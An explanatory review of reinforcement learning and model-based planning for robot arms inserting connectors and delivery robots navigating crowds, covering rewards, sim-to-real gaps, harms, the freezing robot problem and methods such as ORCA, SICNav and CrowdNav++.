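# Reinforcement learning for robot manipulation and navigation among people: the case for, the case against, and the limits of safety

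## Robot policies, learning by trial and error, and what can go wrong

A robot that handles objects or moves among people needs a policy, which is a rule for turning what it senses into what it does next. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to produce a policy. The robot, or a simulated copy of it, tries actions, receives a numerical score for each step, and shifts toward the actions that lead to higher scores. The result is usually a neural network whose workings nobody wrote by hand. Roboticists disagree about whether such policies are safe enough to work near people and fragile objects, and about how to find out.

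Two tasks introduce the ideas in this section. In one, a robot arm has to push a computer memory card into its slot on a motherboard. In the other, a knee-high delivery robot has to get down a busy corridor while people walk in both directions. The arm has to be precise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) reports that errors as small as one millimetre can make a plug fail consistently, and that the arm has to push against friction once plug and socket touch. The delivery robot has far more room for error, but its obstacles are people who decide for themselves where to walk.

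### States, actions and rewards

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained an arm on this memory-card task in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, and their set-up gives a concrete example of each basic term.

The state is everything that affects what happens next, such as where the card is relative to the slot, how it sits in the gripper, and how much friction the slot has. No robot senses all of that, so the observation is only the part its sensors measure. Here, that is images from two cameras on the wrist, the position and velocity of the gripper, and the forces and torques acting on it. The action is a command of six numbers, three for how fast the gripper should move and three for how fast it should turn, and the policy issues a new one ten times a second. The reward is a number that scores each step. Luo and colleagues trained a separate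 network to recognise an inserted card in the camera images and give a reward of 1 when the card is in and 0 otherwise.

For the delivery robot, the state includes the position and speed of every person in the corridor and where each of them intends to go, which no sensor can measure. Its action is a speed and a turning rate. Its reward might be a positive number for arriving, a large negative number for hitting someone and a small negative number for passing too close. Someone has to choose these numbers, and there is no agreed set. Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, list the lack of standard social measures among the field's main setbacks.

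A policy should not chase the reward of the next tenth of a second alone, so RL adds up rewards over the whole attempt. The sum is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The terms r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The goal of RL is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of G over the starting positions, sensor noise and other chance events the robot might meet.

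The discount makes training favor faster policies. Luo and colleagues set γ to 0.97. If the arm seats the card after 4.8 seconds, or 48 steps, the return is 0.97 to the power 48, about 0.23. If it takes 8.3 seconds, the return is about 0.08. Both attempts succeed, but the fast one scores almost three times as much. The policy has no such incentive to be gentle unless a designer includes force in the reward.

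### One cycle of learning

A reward that arrives only at the end leaves a puzzle: which of the 48 actions deserved the credit? RL methods of this kind answer it with a value function. The version that Luo and colleagues use, written Q(s, a), estimates the return that the robot will collect if it takes action a in state s and follows its current policy from then on. (In practice the network has only observations to go on, and treats them as the state.)

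One cycle then runs as follows. The arm reads its sensors, and the policy picks an action with some randomness, so that the arm tries things it would not otherwise try. The arm moves for a tenth of a second and reads its sensors again, and the classifier gives a reward. The system stores what it saw, what it did, what reward it got and what it saw next. Meanwhile a learning program draws batches of these stored steps, half from human demonstrations and half from the robot's own attempts, and moves each estimate toward a target:

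Q(s, a) → r + γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy would take there. Suppose the card is just above the slot, the reward for this step is 0, and the value of the next state and action is 0.50. The target is 0.97 × 0.50, or 0.485. If the current estimate was 0.30, the program raises it. Over many such updates the value of a seated card spreads backwards to the moves that led there. The program also adjusts the policy so that it more often picks actions with high Q, sends the new policy to the arm, and the cycle starts again.

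For the memory card, this took about 32,000 steps, or about 53 minutes of motion, within an hour and a half of training. The system began with 20 human demonstrations, and an operator with a 3D mouse could take over whenever the arm got into trouble. When Luo and colleagues removed both the demonstrations and the corrections, the policy never succeeded on any of the three tasks where they tried this.

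### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning uses recorded demonstrations to train a policy to output what the human did for a given observation. It needs no reward, but this also means that training doesn't measure whether the policy finishes the task.

RL trains a policy to choose actions based on their consequences, which requires a reward and a lot of practice. The policy can outperform any demonstrator, but it can also score well in ways its designers never wanted.

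Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also begins with examples of behaviour, but it infers a reward that the behaviour roughly maximises. A robot can then use that reward in places where it has no demonstrations. This makes IRL attractive for teaching robots polite behaviour in corridors, which most people can demonstrate more easily than they can describe in writing.

Imitation can work well on connectors. Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly*, trained networks on up to 300 demonstrations and reached over 90% success across five connector shapes. On the memory card, Luo and colleagues reached only 29% success with imitation, compared with 100% for RL, although both methods had the same number of practice episodes and a similar amount of human correction. The two findings are compatible because the connectors differed and Kernbach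 and colleagues counted an insertion as successful slightly before electrical contact.

The known weakness of imitation learning is that errors compound. A slightly wrong movement puts the arm where no demonstrator put it. The policy has no examples for that position, so its next movement is worse, and after a few more steps the arm may be unable to recover. Two partial remedies are to train the network to predict several future actions at once and to have a person correct the policy while it runs.

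### Distribution shift and the sim-to-real gap

Compounding error is a special case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it encounters later. In compounding error the policy itself causes the shift, but more often the cause is a change in its surroundings. Luo and colleagues varied the memory card's starting position by four centimetres and six degrees during training, so a fixture outside that range would be new to the policy. Delivery robots encounter larger changes when they work in another part of town. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study, compares a business district with a slower residential one. In the business district, hurried office workers looking at their phones had to stop abruptly for the knee-high robots. In the residential district, families and older people took an interest in the robots, and some playfully blocked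 their way. A policy trained in one district would have little data on how people behave in the other.

Much robot learning happens in simulation, which adds its own distribution shift, but there are strong reasons to accept this. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that collecting trial-and-error experience on physical robots is often inefficient, unsafe or both. In its plain form, RL learns to avoid collisions by having them. The memory-card arm could practise on real hardware because its attempts lasted ten seconds at most, a scripted motion reset the scene, and a person stood by. A robot learning in a corridor full of pedestrians would have none of these conditions. A simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, without risk of injuring anyone.

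The price is that the simulated world is wrong in places. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that roboticists often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The performance gap is the difference that this makes to a particular policy:

performance gap = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

where J is the expected return of policy π in each environment. The phrase "sim-to-real gap" here means the performance gap: what a policy loses when it leaves the simulator for a real robot. The distinction matters because no simulator can be perfect, and none has to be. A policy that tolerates the differences can transfer well from a crude simulator.

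Simulators are weak at modelling both of the example tasks. Real surfaces deform, stick and slip, but simulators save computing time by treating contacts as points and simplifying friction. Simulated people are even less realistic. Aljalbout and colleagues describe them as simplified agents with preset motion patterns and basic reactions to the robot. A common choice is ORCA, a geometric rule under which each agent does half of the avoiding. A policy can exploit such errors. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, driving straight at them earns a high return, and a policy that learns to do this will look excellent in simulation but fail when a real person is reading a text message and doesn't move.

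### Three kinds of harm

Collision is the obvious danger with delivery robots. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reported a lawsuit alleging that a delivery robot hit a woman repeatedly. People can also be hurt without touching the robot. On the evening of 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing against a red light and a city bus braked hard. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). A safety record that counted only contacts between robots and people would leave out these injuries.

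A robot arm has to touch things to do its work, so the harm comes from excessive contact force. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, distinguish the spike in force when two surfaces first meet from pressure that lasts too long. Either can damage the part or the tool, or injure a person working alongside. They therefore define safety by an envelope of forces over time, with limits on how large a force is, how quickly it rises and how much of it builds up during an impact. The right limits depend on the object, because a force that seats one connector may crack another.

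Robots can make people uncomfortable or obstruct them without touching them. Kabir and Mysorewala list some of the norms involved, such as keeping a suitable distance and not passing between people who are talking. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study in which researchers walked alongside delivery robots in crowded streets, describes an asymmetry in which people continually make way for the robot. The robot may log a smooth trip because everyone else avoided it. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that several delivery robots clustered on a Chicago sidewalk at the end of August 2026 after what their operator called a deployment error. A robot also obstructs people when it stops because every path looks too risky, which is known as the freezing robot problem.

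These harms pull against each other. A delivery robot that keeps a wide margin from everyone will collide less and block more.

### Why average success says little about rare harm

Luo and colleagues report 100 successes in 100 trials on the memory card task. This is strong evidence that the policy can do the task, but weak evidence about how often it causes damage. A policy that broke one slot in every thousand attempts would still have about a 90% chance of completing 100 trials without breaking any.

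More trials would help with that problem but not with another, which is that an attempt can succeed and still cause harm. The memory-card reward depends on whether the card looks inserted, so an attempt that bent a contact while seating the card would count as a success in both training and the final score.

Penalising harm in the reward does not guarantee that a policy will avoid it, because expected return is an average. Suppose a designer adds a penalty of 10 for breaking the slot, when a fast insertion earns a return of 0.23. If the slot breaks once per thousand attempts, the penalty lowers the expected return by about 0.01. Slowing down from 48 steps to 60 to avoid the breakage would lower it by about 0.07, so a policy that maximises expected return will keep the faster speed and still occasionally break the slot. The designer can raise the penalty, but needs to know roughly how rare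 the harm is to choose a large enough one.

Rare harms often come from combinations of ordinary conditions. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reports the operator's explanation that the robot in the Tallinn case misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle lights lined up. This explanation concerns faulty perception and does not show whether any part of the robot learned by RL. But it shows how a robot could be tested at many junctions, by day and by night, without encountering that combination.

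Tang and colleagues grade learned policies by where they have worked, from level 0 (tested only in simulation), through laboratory and field trials, to level 5 (deployed in a commercial product). This is a good measure of maturity, but two policies at the same level could differ a hundredfold in how often they hurt someone.

### Three positions

Advocates of learned policies argue that physical contact and crowds are too complicated to model by hand, so a neural network trained on enough varied experience should choose the robot's actions directly.

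Advocates of model-based planning want the robot to compute its motion from an explicit model of itself, the obstacles and the people around it, so that engineers can inspect the model's assumptions and impose limits.

Advocates of a separate safety layer let a learned policy propose each action, then use a filter to change or block any action that a model predicts will cause harm.

Working systems often combine more than one of these approaches. The learned policy of Luo and colleagues sends its commands to a conventional controller, which limits them so that random exploration does not wreck the hardware. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) deals with inserting an industrial connector that has only 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres of tolerance. It uses scripted motions for the approach, the rough alignment and the steps after contact, and uses learning only for the insertion.

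## The case for planners with explicit models of people

Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023) write in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation* that, to the best of their knowledge, most real-world service robots still navigate with planners, which compute a robot's motion from an explicit model. The reason they give is that companies can test, deploy and debug such systems with confidence. In *Safe Gap-based Planning in Dynamic Settings*, Asselmeier, Zaro and colleagues (2025) still described hand-engineered geometric methods as dominant in industry.

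The advantage is clearest after something has gone wrong. Suppose the delivery robot in the corridor brushes someone's elbow. An engineer can replay the sensor log and see where the robot thought the person was, where it expected the person to go, and how much room its plan left. If the margin was too small, the engineer can widen it and replay the log to check that the new plan avoids the person. If a neural network had chosen the motion, the engineer would usually add examples, retrain the network, and check that everything that worked before still did.

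Planners also allow proofs, under certain conditions. Asselmeier and colleagues prove that their planner, which steers through the gaps between moving obstacles, passes through a gap without collision under ideal conditions. For planners of this kind, ideal conditions have meant a robot that sees in every direction, can immediately move in any direction and has no width. No delivery robot meets these conditions, but an engineer can at least list how a given robot departs from them, and Asselmeier and colleagues add safety modules to deal with those departures.

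### Three ways to choose the next movement

The dynamic window approach dates from 1997 and is still widely used. It considers only the commands that the robot could carry out in the next instant. If the robot is travelling at 0.8 metres per second and its motors can change that by 0.1 before the next decision, the window runs from 0.7 to 0.9, along with a similar range of turning rates. The planner samples pairs of speed and turning rate from the window and traces the arc each would produce. It discards any arc on which the robot could not brake before hitting something, then scores the rest for progress toward the goal, clearance and speed. The robot follows the highest-scoring arc for a fraction of a second, and the process repeats.

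In its basic form, the method treats every obstacle as stationary, which works for walls. But a person walking at 1.3 metres per second moves 2.6 metres in two seconds, so the robot may swerve around a spot the person is about to leave, or head for one the person is about to enter.

ORCA takes motion into account and divides the work of avoiding a collision equally between two agents. It starts from a velocity obstacle, the set of relative velocities that would make the agents collide within a given time. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian are 4 metres apart, approaching head-on at a combined 2 metres per second, and their centres must stay at least 0.6 metres apart. The smallest change in relative velocity that avoids a collision is about 0.3 metres per second, almost all of it sideways. ORCA has the robot contribute 0.15 and assumes the pedestrian will contribute the other 0.15.

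Each neighbour therefore rules out half of the velocities that the robot could choose, everything on one side of a straight line. The robot then solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |v − v_pref|²  subject to  |v| ≤ v_max  and  n_j · v ≥ ρ_j for every neighbour j

Here v_pref is the velocity that would take the robot straight to its goal, and n_j and ρ_j describe the line for neighbour j. The robot picks the permitted velocity closest to v_pref. If every agent follows the rule and a permitted velocity exists, nobody collides within the time limit. In a dense crowd there may be no permitted velocity. ORCA then shifts all the lines back by the same amount until a velocity is permitted, but the guarantee against collisions no longer holds.

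Model predictive control (MPC) plans a whole sequence of movements instead of a single velocity. A typical version minimises the robot's distance from its goal, plus a penalty for effort, over the next one or two seconds. It does so under the condition that, at every step k and for every person i,

|robot position at k − predicted position of person i at k| ≥ r_robot + r_person

where the two r's are the radii of safety circles around the robot and the person. Some versions replace this hard limit with a rising penalty for coming close. The robot executes only the first step of the plan, looks again and replans, commonly ten times a second.

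MPC needs a forecast of where people will go. The simplest forecast assumes constant velocity, so a person now at p₀ and moving at velocity v will be at p₀ + vt after t seconds. This ignores turning, stopping and any reaction to the robot, but it is still hard to beat on the standard recordings of pedestrians. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) point out in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* that people in these recordings mostly walk in straight lines toward a goal and cooperate with each other.

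### How closely a plain planner matches a human driver

Raj and colleagues tested how often simple planners behave acceptably around people. They used SCAND, a set of recordings in which four people steered two robots politely around a busy university campus by remote control. Its 138 trajectories total 8.7 hours and 25 miles. At each moment, the researchers gave a planner the recorded sensor data and a goal 10 metres further along the operator's route, and compared the planner's path with the operator's.

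A path counted as socially compliant if its Hausdorff distance from the demonstration was below a threshold. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. A distance of 1 metre means that neither path strays more than a metre from the other.

Raj and colleagues compared four planners, three of which had features designed for moving among people. The fourth, a standard open-source package called move_base, matched the human's path best. It finds a shortest route on a map and follows it with the dynamic window approach. It stayed within 1 metre of the human's path in over 80% of scenarios. In roughly 5% of scenarios, the planners were more than 3 metres off. Raj and colleagues examined 50 of these and found that many called for reasoning that no geometric planner does, such as predicting that people in a queue will make room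 for someone who edges toward it.

The one-metre tolerance behind the 80% figure is large for a pavement. If the human operator steered 80 centimetres to the side to avoid a pedestrian, a planned path straight through that pedestrian could still count as compliant. The measure also ignores timing, so it can't distinguish waiting for someone to cross from cutting in front of them. It can also penalise a polite robot for going left where the demonstrator went right. The figure does show that most of the journey involved no social difficulty.

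Raj and colleagues then trained a network on SCAND by behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. On SCAND recordings held back from training, the network matched the human paths better than the move_base planner did. On new demonstrations staged in a lab, with people approaching head-on, crossing or walking ahead of the robot, the network's accuracy fell sharply while move_base did as well as before. This is good evidence that a planner's competence depends less than a cloned network's on where its designers collected data. It is not evidence against RL, because the network copied recordings and did not learn by trial and error. Raj and colleagues also describe their method as a simple one that others could improve on.

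Their own proposal was a hybrid. A classifier predicts whether move_base is about to produce a path unlike a human's. If so, control passes to a second network, trained only on the scenarios that move_base got wrong. Whenever the robot comes too close to an obstacle, move_base takes over again. The researchers tried all three systems on a wheeled robot (Jackal) and a four-legged one (Spot), with ten people rating each kind of encounter. Higher scores are better:

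| Robot and encounter | move_base | Behaviour cloning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Jackal, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Jackal, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Spot, head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Spot, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Spot, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

The hybrid came first in four of the six cases and close behind move_base, the plain planner, in the other two. On the Jackal, behaviour cloning alone often failed to reach the goal or needed the researchers to step in to prevent a collision. Move_base did worst in three of the six cases, so people did notice its poor social behaviour even though its paths usually resembled a human's.

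### Whether better forecasts help

If planners fall short around people, one obvious suspect is the crude forecast. Mavrogiannis, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *Winding Through*, argue that a planner can keep constant velocity as long as it understands what it means to pass someone. Picture an arrow from the robot to an oncoming person. As the two pass, the arrow swings from pointing ahead to pointing behind, which is about half a turn. It swings one way if they pass on the right and the other way if they pass on the left. The planner adds up the swing along each candidate path:

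λ = (1/2π) × (sum of the changes in the arrow's angle)

It then favours paths with a high λ², averaged over the people in front. Squaring removes the sign, so the robot has no preferred side. But a robot that starts to pass on the left and then switches to the right swings the arrow back and loses the λ² it had gained, so the planner tends to pick a side early and stick to it.

Mavrogiannis and colleagues compared this planner with CADRL, a collision-avoidance policy trained by deep RL over millions of episodes. In simulation with three ORCA pedestrians, the planner's closest approach to anyone averaged 0.83 metres, against 0.68 for CADRL, though the planner took longer to arrive (11.5 seconds against 9.8). They then ran 60 lab trials with three members of their team walking around the robot, 20 each for the planner, CADRL and a robot that drove straight ahead without avoiding anyone. In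 these trials, the planner kept further from people than CADRL and took about as long.

This result supports planning only when combined with learning, because in the lab the planner chose among candidate paths drawn from CADRL itself. In simulation with ORCA pedestrians, the planner kept about the same clearance as CADRL when its candidates were straight lines. The walkers in the lab were also told to treat the robot as a walking human, and Mavrogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that both the forecast and the passing strategy would fail with distracted or hurried pedestrians.

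Poddar and colleagues tested forecasting directly by changing the predictor while keeping the MPC planner the same. They used the same type of robot, which balances on a ball, in a space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres. One predictor assumed that people move at constant velocity. The other, S-GAN, was a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians, and the planner took 20 possible futures from it at a time. The researchers tested the robot with three cooperative people, with one person who walked straight on and left all the avoiding to the robot, and with one distracted person who turned back partway.

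S-GAN forecast people's movements more accurately than constant velocity in all three conditions. With cooperative walkers, its average error was 0.26 metres, against 0.39 for constant velocity. Yet the robot's clearance and travel time did not differ significantly between the two predictors. Poddar and colleagues suggest that even the better forecasts were often wrong by close to a metre, which is a lot in a small room. They also point out that S-GAN forecasts the people and the robot together, so its forecast for the people no longer applies when the planner sends the robot somewhere else. The study also ran only 20 trials per predictor in the cooperative condition and 10 in the others, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

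A later study by Aslam, Derajic and colleagues (2025), *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction*, did find a benefit. They put a small neural predictor into the MPC planner of a delivery robot and ran ten scripted scenes with it and ten with constant-velocity prediction. With the learned predictor, the robot's closest approach averaged 0.50 metres instead of 0.31 with one pedestrian, 0.30 instead of 0.22 with two, and 0.26 instead of 0.19 with three. They also conclude that the robot arrived faster, but their measurements show this only for one pedestrian. With two pedestrians, the robot took 25 seconds using the learned predictor and 20 using constant velocity, and with three it took 21 and 19.

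These figures come from three or four runs per crowd size, with no significance tests. Constant velocity also had more than twice as much error with one pedestrian as with two, which suggests that a few odd runs had a large effect on the averages. Learned forecasts may well add some distance, but neither study shows that they change what a planner can do in a crowd.

### The freezing robot problem

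The main objection to planners is the freezing robot problem, in which the robot stops completely or makes needless manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause studied this problem in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010).

A small example shows how this comes about. Two people walk side by side toward a delivery robot along a passage 3 metres wide, each in the middle of their own half. The planner treats each person as blocking a strip 1 metre wide, which already includes room for the robot's body. Either person might drift, so the planner widens the strip by 0.3 metres per second on each side. After t seconds, each person blocks

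w(t) = 1 + 0.6t metres

At t = 0, half a metre is free between the strips and a quarter of a metre beside each wall. All the gaps close when 2(1 + 0.6t) = 3, at t ≈ 0.8 seconds. If the robot will reach the pair in two seconds, the planner predicts that each person will block 2.2 metres by then. It finds no way through and stops, even though the two people would probably have moved apart to let the robot pass.

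More accurate forecasts can delay freezing, but they don't always prevent it. If the strips widened half as fast, the passage would stay open for about 1.7 seconds. But if three people walk abreast in the same passage, their 1-metre strips fill it from the start, and the robot is stuck even if the planner knows exactly where each person would walk without the robot there. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) makes the general point that even perfect prediction of each individual does not prevent freezing if the planner has no model of cooperation between people and robot. This also helps explain why Poddar and colleagues gained so little from better forecasts.

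A designer can make the robot bolder by shrinking the strips or ignoring the uncertainty, but then it will sometimes drive at people who don't move. Raj and colleagues, who are otherwise sympathetic to planners, say that tuning can't make a geometric system both safe and efficient in social situations.

### Planning with people who react

Supporters of planners reply that freezing comes from a bad model of people, not from planning itself. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, a follow-up to Trautman and Krause's work, argues that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates cooperation. The paper therefore models the paths of people and robot jointly.

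*SICNav* (Samavi, Han and colleagues, 2023) builds the same idea into MPC. Its planner solves two layers of problems at once. The upper layer searches for the best robot motion, subject to hard limits on how close the robot may come to anyone. The lower layer contains one ORCA problem per person, which predicts how that person would respond to the motion being evaluated. To make this solvable in practice, the planner replaces each lower problem with the mathematical conditions that its solution must satisfy. In the passage example, the planner can evaluate a slow approach to the gap, calculate that both people would shift outward, and choose that approach because the gap would be wide enough when the robot arrives.

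Samavi and colleagues tested the planner in 500 simulated scenarios in which the robot and three pedestrians had to get through a doorway 1 metre wide. The robot always reached its goal, in 4.4 seconds on average. An otherwise identical planner with constant-velocity forecasts succeeded 98% of the time and took 7.1 seconds. With the dynamic window approach, the robot succeeded 57% of the time and stood still for more than half of the time steps.

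The simulated pedestrians followed ORCA, the same rule SICNav uses to model them. SICNav also did well when they followed a different rule, but simulated crowds generally make collisions easy to avoid. Poddar and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent that made no attempt to avoid anyone was safer among ORCA pedestrians than one that followed ORCA, because the pedestrians yielded so readily.

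In 80 lab runs with real people, the gains were smaller. With three people, SICNav strayed 0.17 metres from the shortest path on average, compared with 0.27 for the constant-velocity planner, and spent 0.36 seconds per run too close to someone, compared with 0.77. With one or two people, SICNav spent slightly longer too close than the constant-velocity planner did.

Samavi and colleagues had two people walk straight at the robot without making way for it. The planner kept wrongly predicting that they would step around the robot. But it replanned ten times a second, so each new plan began with the robot backing away, and the robot retreated until they stopped. Replanning can make up for a bad model of people as long as the robot has somewhere to go. Here, the robot could not have backed away if a wall or another pedestrian had been behind it.

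The method also needs more computation as crowds grow, because the size of the optimisation problem rises with the square of the number of people. Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, therefore modelled only the two people who would reach the robot soonest and treated everyone else as a static obstacle. Their robot covered 6.73 kilometres of campus, pavement and corridor in an hour and 51 minutes, and its operators took over 49 times, or about once every 140 metres. More than half of the takeovers happened on pavements, where the researchers mainly blame the robot's inability to detect downward steps, which is a fault in perception rather than in the planner. The robot saw only about three people at a time on average, though, so the trial provides little evidence about dense crowds.

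A planner that predicts that people will yield can also make them yield. *SICNav-Diffusion* (Samavi, Lem and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of the planner that used different methods to predict where each person wanted to go. Over 240 lab runs with up to three people, the robot spent the least time within 0.45 metres of anyone when the planner extended each person's current velocity. This was because people were moving further out of their way, so the result does not show that this version was the safest. In one run, a person veered away from their direct route, and the planner treated the new direction as the one the person wanted to take. It then turned the robot toward the space it predicted would be free, which pushed the person even further off course.

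A policy trained among simulated pedestrians who always step aside can make a similar mistake, but SICNav's assumption is explicit, so the researchers could trace the fault and replace the part responsible. They replaced it with a neural network that forecasts everyone's movements jointly. The network correctly predicted that the person would return to their route, and it produced the best navigation of the versions tested, even though its forecasts were not consistently the most accurate. The robot then drove 8.86 kilometres outdoors, with up to eight pedestrians around it at once, and operated autonomously 99% of the time. This version still has explicit limits on distance, but they apply to people's predicted positions, which now come largely from a learned network.

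## The case for learning to move through crowds by trial and error

A planner such as SICNav recomputes people's reactions at every step, which takes a lot of computing power in a crowd. Advocates of RL want to do most of this computation before the robot meets anyone.

The argument for trial and error starts from the fact that people adjust their paths to a robot. How they adjust depends on things the robot can't observe, such as where each person is going and how willing they are to step aside, so any explicit model will be rough. RL can instead learn from the consequences of the robot's actions. If edging toward a gap usually makes people widen it, that action earns high returns in training, and the policy comes to choose it. The trained robot can then choose each action with a quick calculation instead of solving a joint planning problem.

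In *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016) made the computational part of this argument for CADRL, the policy that Mavrogiannis and colleagues later compared with their planner. Several well-known designs followed, each fixing a weakness in an earlier one.

### From one person to a crowd

CADRL's network handles one robot and one other agent. Its inputs are the robot's distance to its goal, its preferred speed, its heading, and the position, velocity and radius of both agents. Its output is a single number, the value of the situation:

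V ≈ γ^(t × v_pref)

Here t is the time the robot still needs to reach its goal and v_pref is its preferred speed. If γ is 0.9 and the preferred speed is 1 metre per second, a robot six seconds from its goal has a value of 0.53, and one seven seconds away has a value of 0.48.

The robot chooses a movement by testing 35 candidate velocities in its model. For each one, it assumes that the other agent will keep its recent velocity for one second, computes where both will be, and uses the network to estimate the value of the resulting state. Suppose someone is crossing the robot's path. If driving straight on would force a swerve and leave the robot seven seconds from its goal, while passing behind the person would leave it six seconds away, the robot passes behind. CADRL therefore plans only one second ahead and relies on a learned estimate for everything after that.

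Chen and colleagues first trained the network on 500 paths generated by ORCA. Two copies of it then trained by avoiding each other in simulation for 1,000 episodes. Agents often drove straight at their goals and relied on the other to yield, so the researchers added a penalty for arriving quickly while the other agent was badly delayed. In simulations with four agents, avoiding each other added an average of 0.31 seconds to travel time with CADRL and 0.69 with ORCA, with most of the benefit in the harder cases.

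In a larger group, CADRL scores each candidate velocity against each neighbour separately and picks the velocity whose worst score is highest. This misses combined effects. For example, two people about to close the gap between them may each look harmless when scored separately.

At EPFL in Lausanne, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, addressed this with SARL. Its inputs are similar, but they cover everyone at once. For each person i, the network computes a list of features h_i and an attention score α_i, then combines them:

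c = Σ w_i h_i,  where w_i = exp(α_i) / Σ_j exp(α_j)

If three people have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The summary c has the same length however many people there are. The network turns c into a value, and the robot compares 80 velocities much as CADRL does. The training crowd was made up of ORCA pedestrians crossing a circle with a radius of 4 metres.

SARL still needed each person's velocity and size, which are hard to measure accurately, and it evaluated the crowd from a single snapshot. During training, its one-step lookahead also used people's true next positions from the simulator, which a real robot has to forecast.

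### Adding memory and forecasts

*Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2020) introduced DS-RNN, which removed these requirements by using only people's positions and the robot's own state as input. DS-RNN represents the scene as a graph, with links from the robot to each person and from the robot to its own previous state. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, process these links and can infer motion from a series of positions. DS-RNN then outputs the robot's next velocity, without lookahead. Liu and colleagues trained it without demonstrations for 10 million steps, in crowds of 5 to 20 ORCA pedestrians.

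The graph had no links between people, and the network had no explicit forecast of where anyone was going. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2022), from the same team, added both in a policy that later papers call CrowdNav++. Its inputs include each person's current position and five predicted positions, and its output is again a velocity. The reward also penalises the robot for entering a predicted position. The penalty is 20/2^k for a position k steps ahead, so it is 10 for the next step and 5 for the one after.

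The researchers trained and tested this policy with up to 20 ORCA pedestrians in a 12-metre square. It succeeded in 67% of test runs without forecasts, 87% with constant-velocity forecasts and 89% with a neural predictor. Even with people's actual future paths, it reached only 90%. The neural predictor did reduce the share of time the robot spent in someone's upcoming path, from 7.0% with constant-velocity forecasts to 4.2%. The version without forecasts also trained without the penalty, so the jump from 67% to 87% may come as much from the penalty as from the forecasts.

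A policy that relies on forecasts of people's movements can fail when those forecasts are wrong. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added a running estimate of how far off recent forecasts for each person have been. They used constrained RL, which maximises reward while keeping a separate cost within a limit. Their cost measures how deeply the robot enters the space around people and their predicted positions, and that space grows as the forecasts get worse. In simulated crowds like those used in training, the policy succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 86% for CrowdNav++, but took 17.5 seconds per trip instead of 15.0.

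### Training among people who do not react

DS-RNN, CrowdNav++ and Yao and colleagues' policy all trained among simulated people who avoid one another but do not react to the robot. This is still common, and *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) does the same. Hiding the robot from the simulated people keeps the policy from learning to exploit people who always step aside.

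This is a problem for the original argument, because the policy can't learn from people adjusting to the robot if nobody in training does so. It learns to find a path between moving people, which is useful, but it gets no practice at negotiating with them.

Yao and colleagues tested both kinds of training. A policy trained among people who avoid the robot succeeded 99% of the time with such people, but only 50% of the time with people who ignored it, and the rest of those runs ended in collisions. A policy trained among people who ignore the robot succeeded 97% of the time with such people and 99.9% with people who avoided it. These results are a good practical reason to hide the robot from the simulated people during training. They also mean that, with these simulated people, the policy that learned from mutual adjustment came to depend on it.

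*SNAP* (Wolfram, Roth and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course, training a policy for a four-legged robot among simulated pedestrians who slow down for it only some of the time. This should discourage the policy from relying on anyone to yield, but slowing down at random is still very different from how people respond to a robot.

### Speed and scale

Yao and colleagues write that RL policies are faster and more scalable than planners based on optimisation or rules, because a decision takes milliseconds. This is a real advantage over planners that optimise everyone's movements jointly. The policy described by Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) in *TASC* needed less than 10 milliseconds per decision on a commercial service robot.

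The claim is weaker against ORCA, which also needs little computation. Yao and colleagues report timings only for their own system, in which the slowest module on average was the neural network that forecasts pedestrians' paths. A planner using the same forecasts would have the same delay. Learned policies can also slow down as the number of agents grows. CADRL took 5.7 milliseconds per decision with two agents and 62 with ten.

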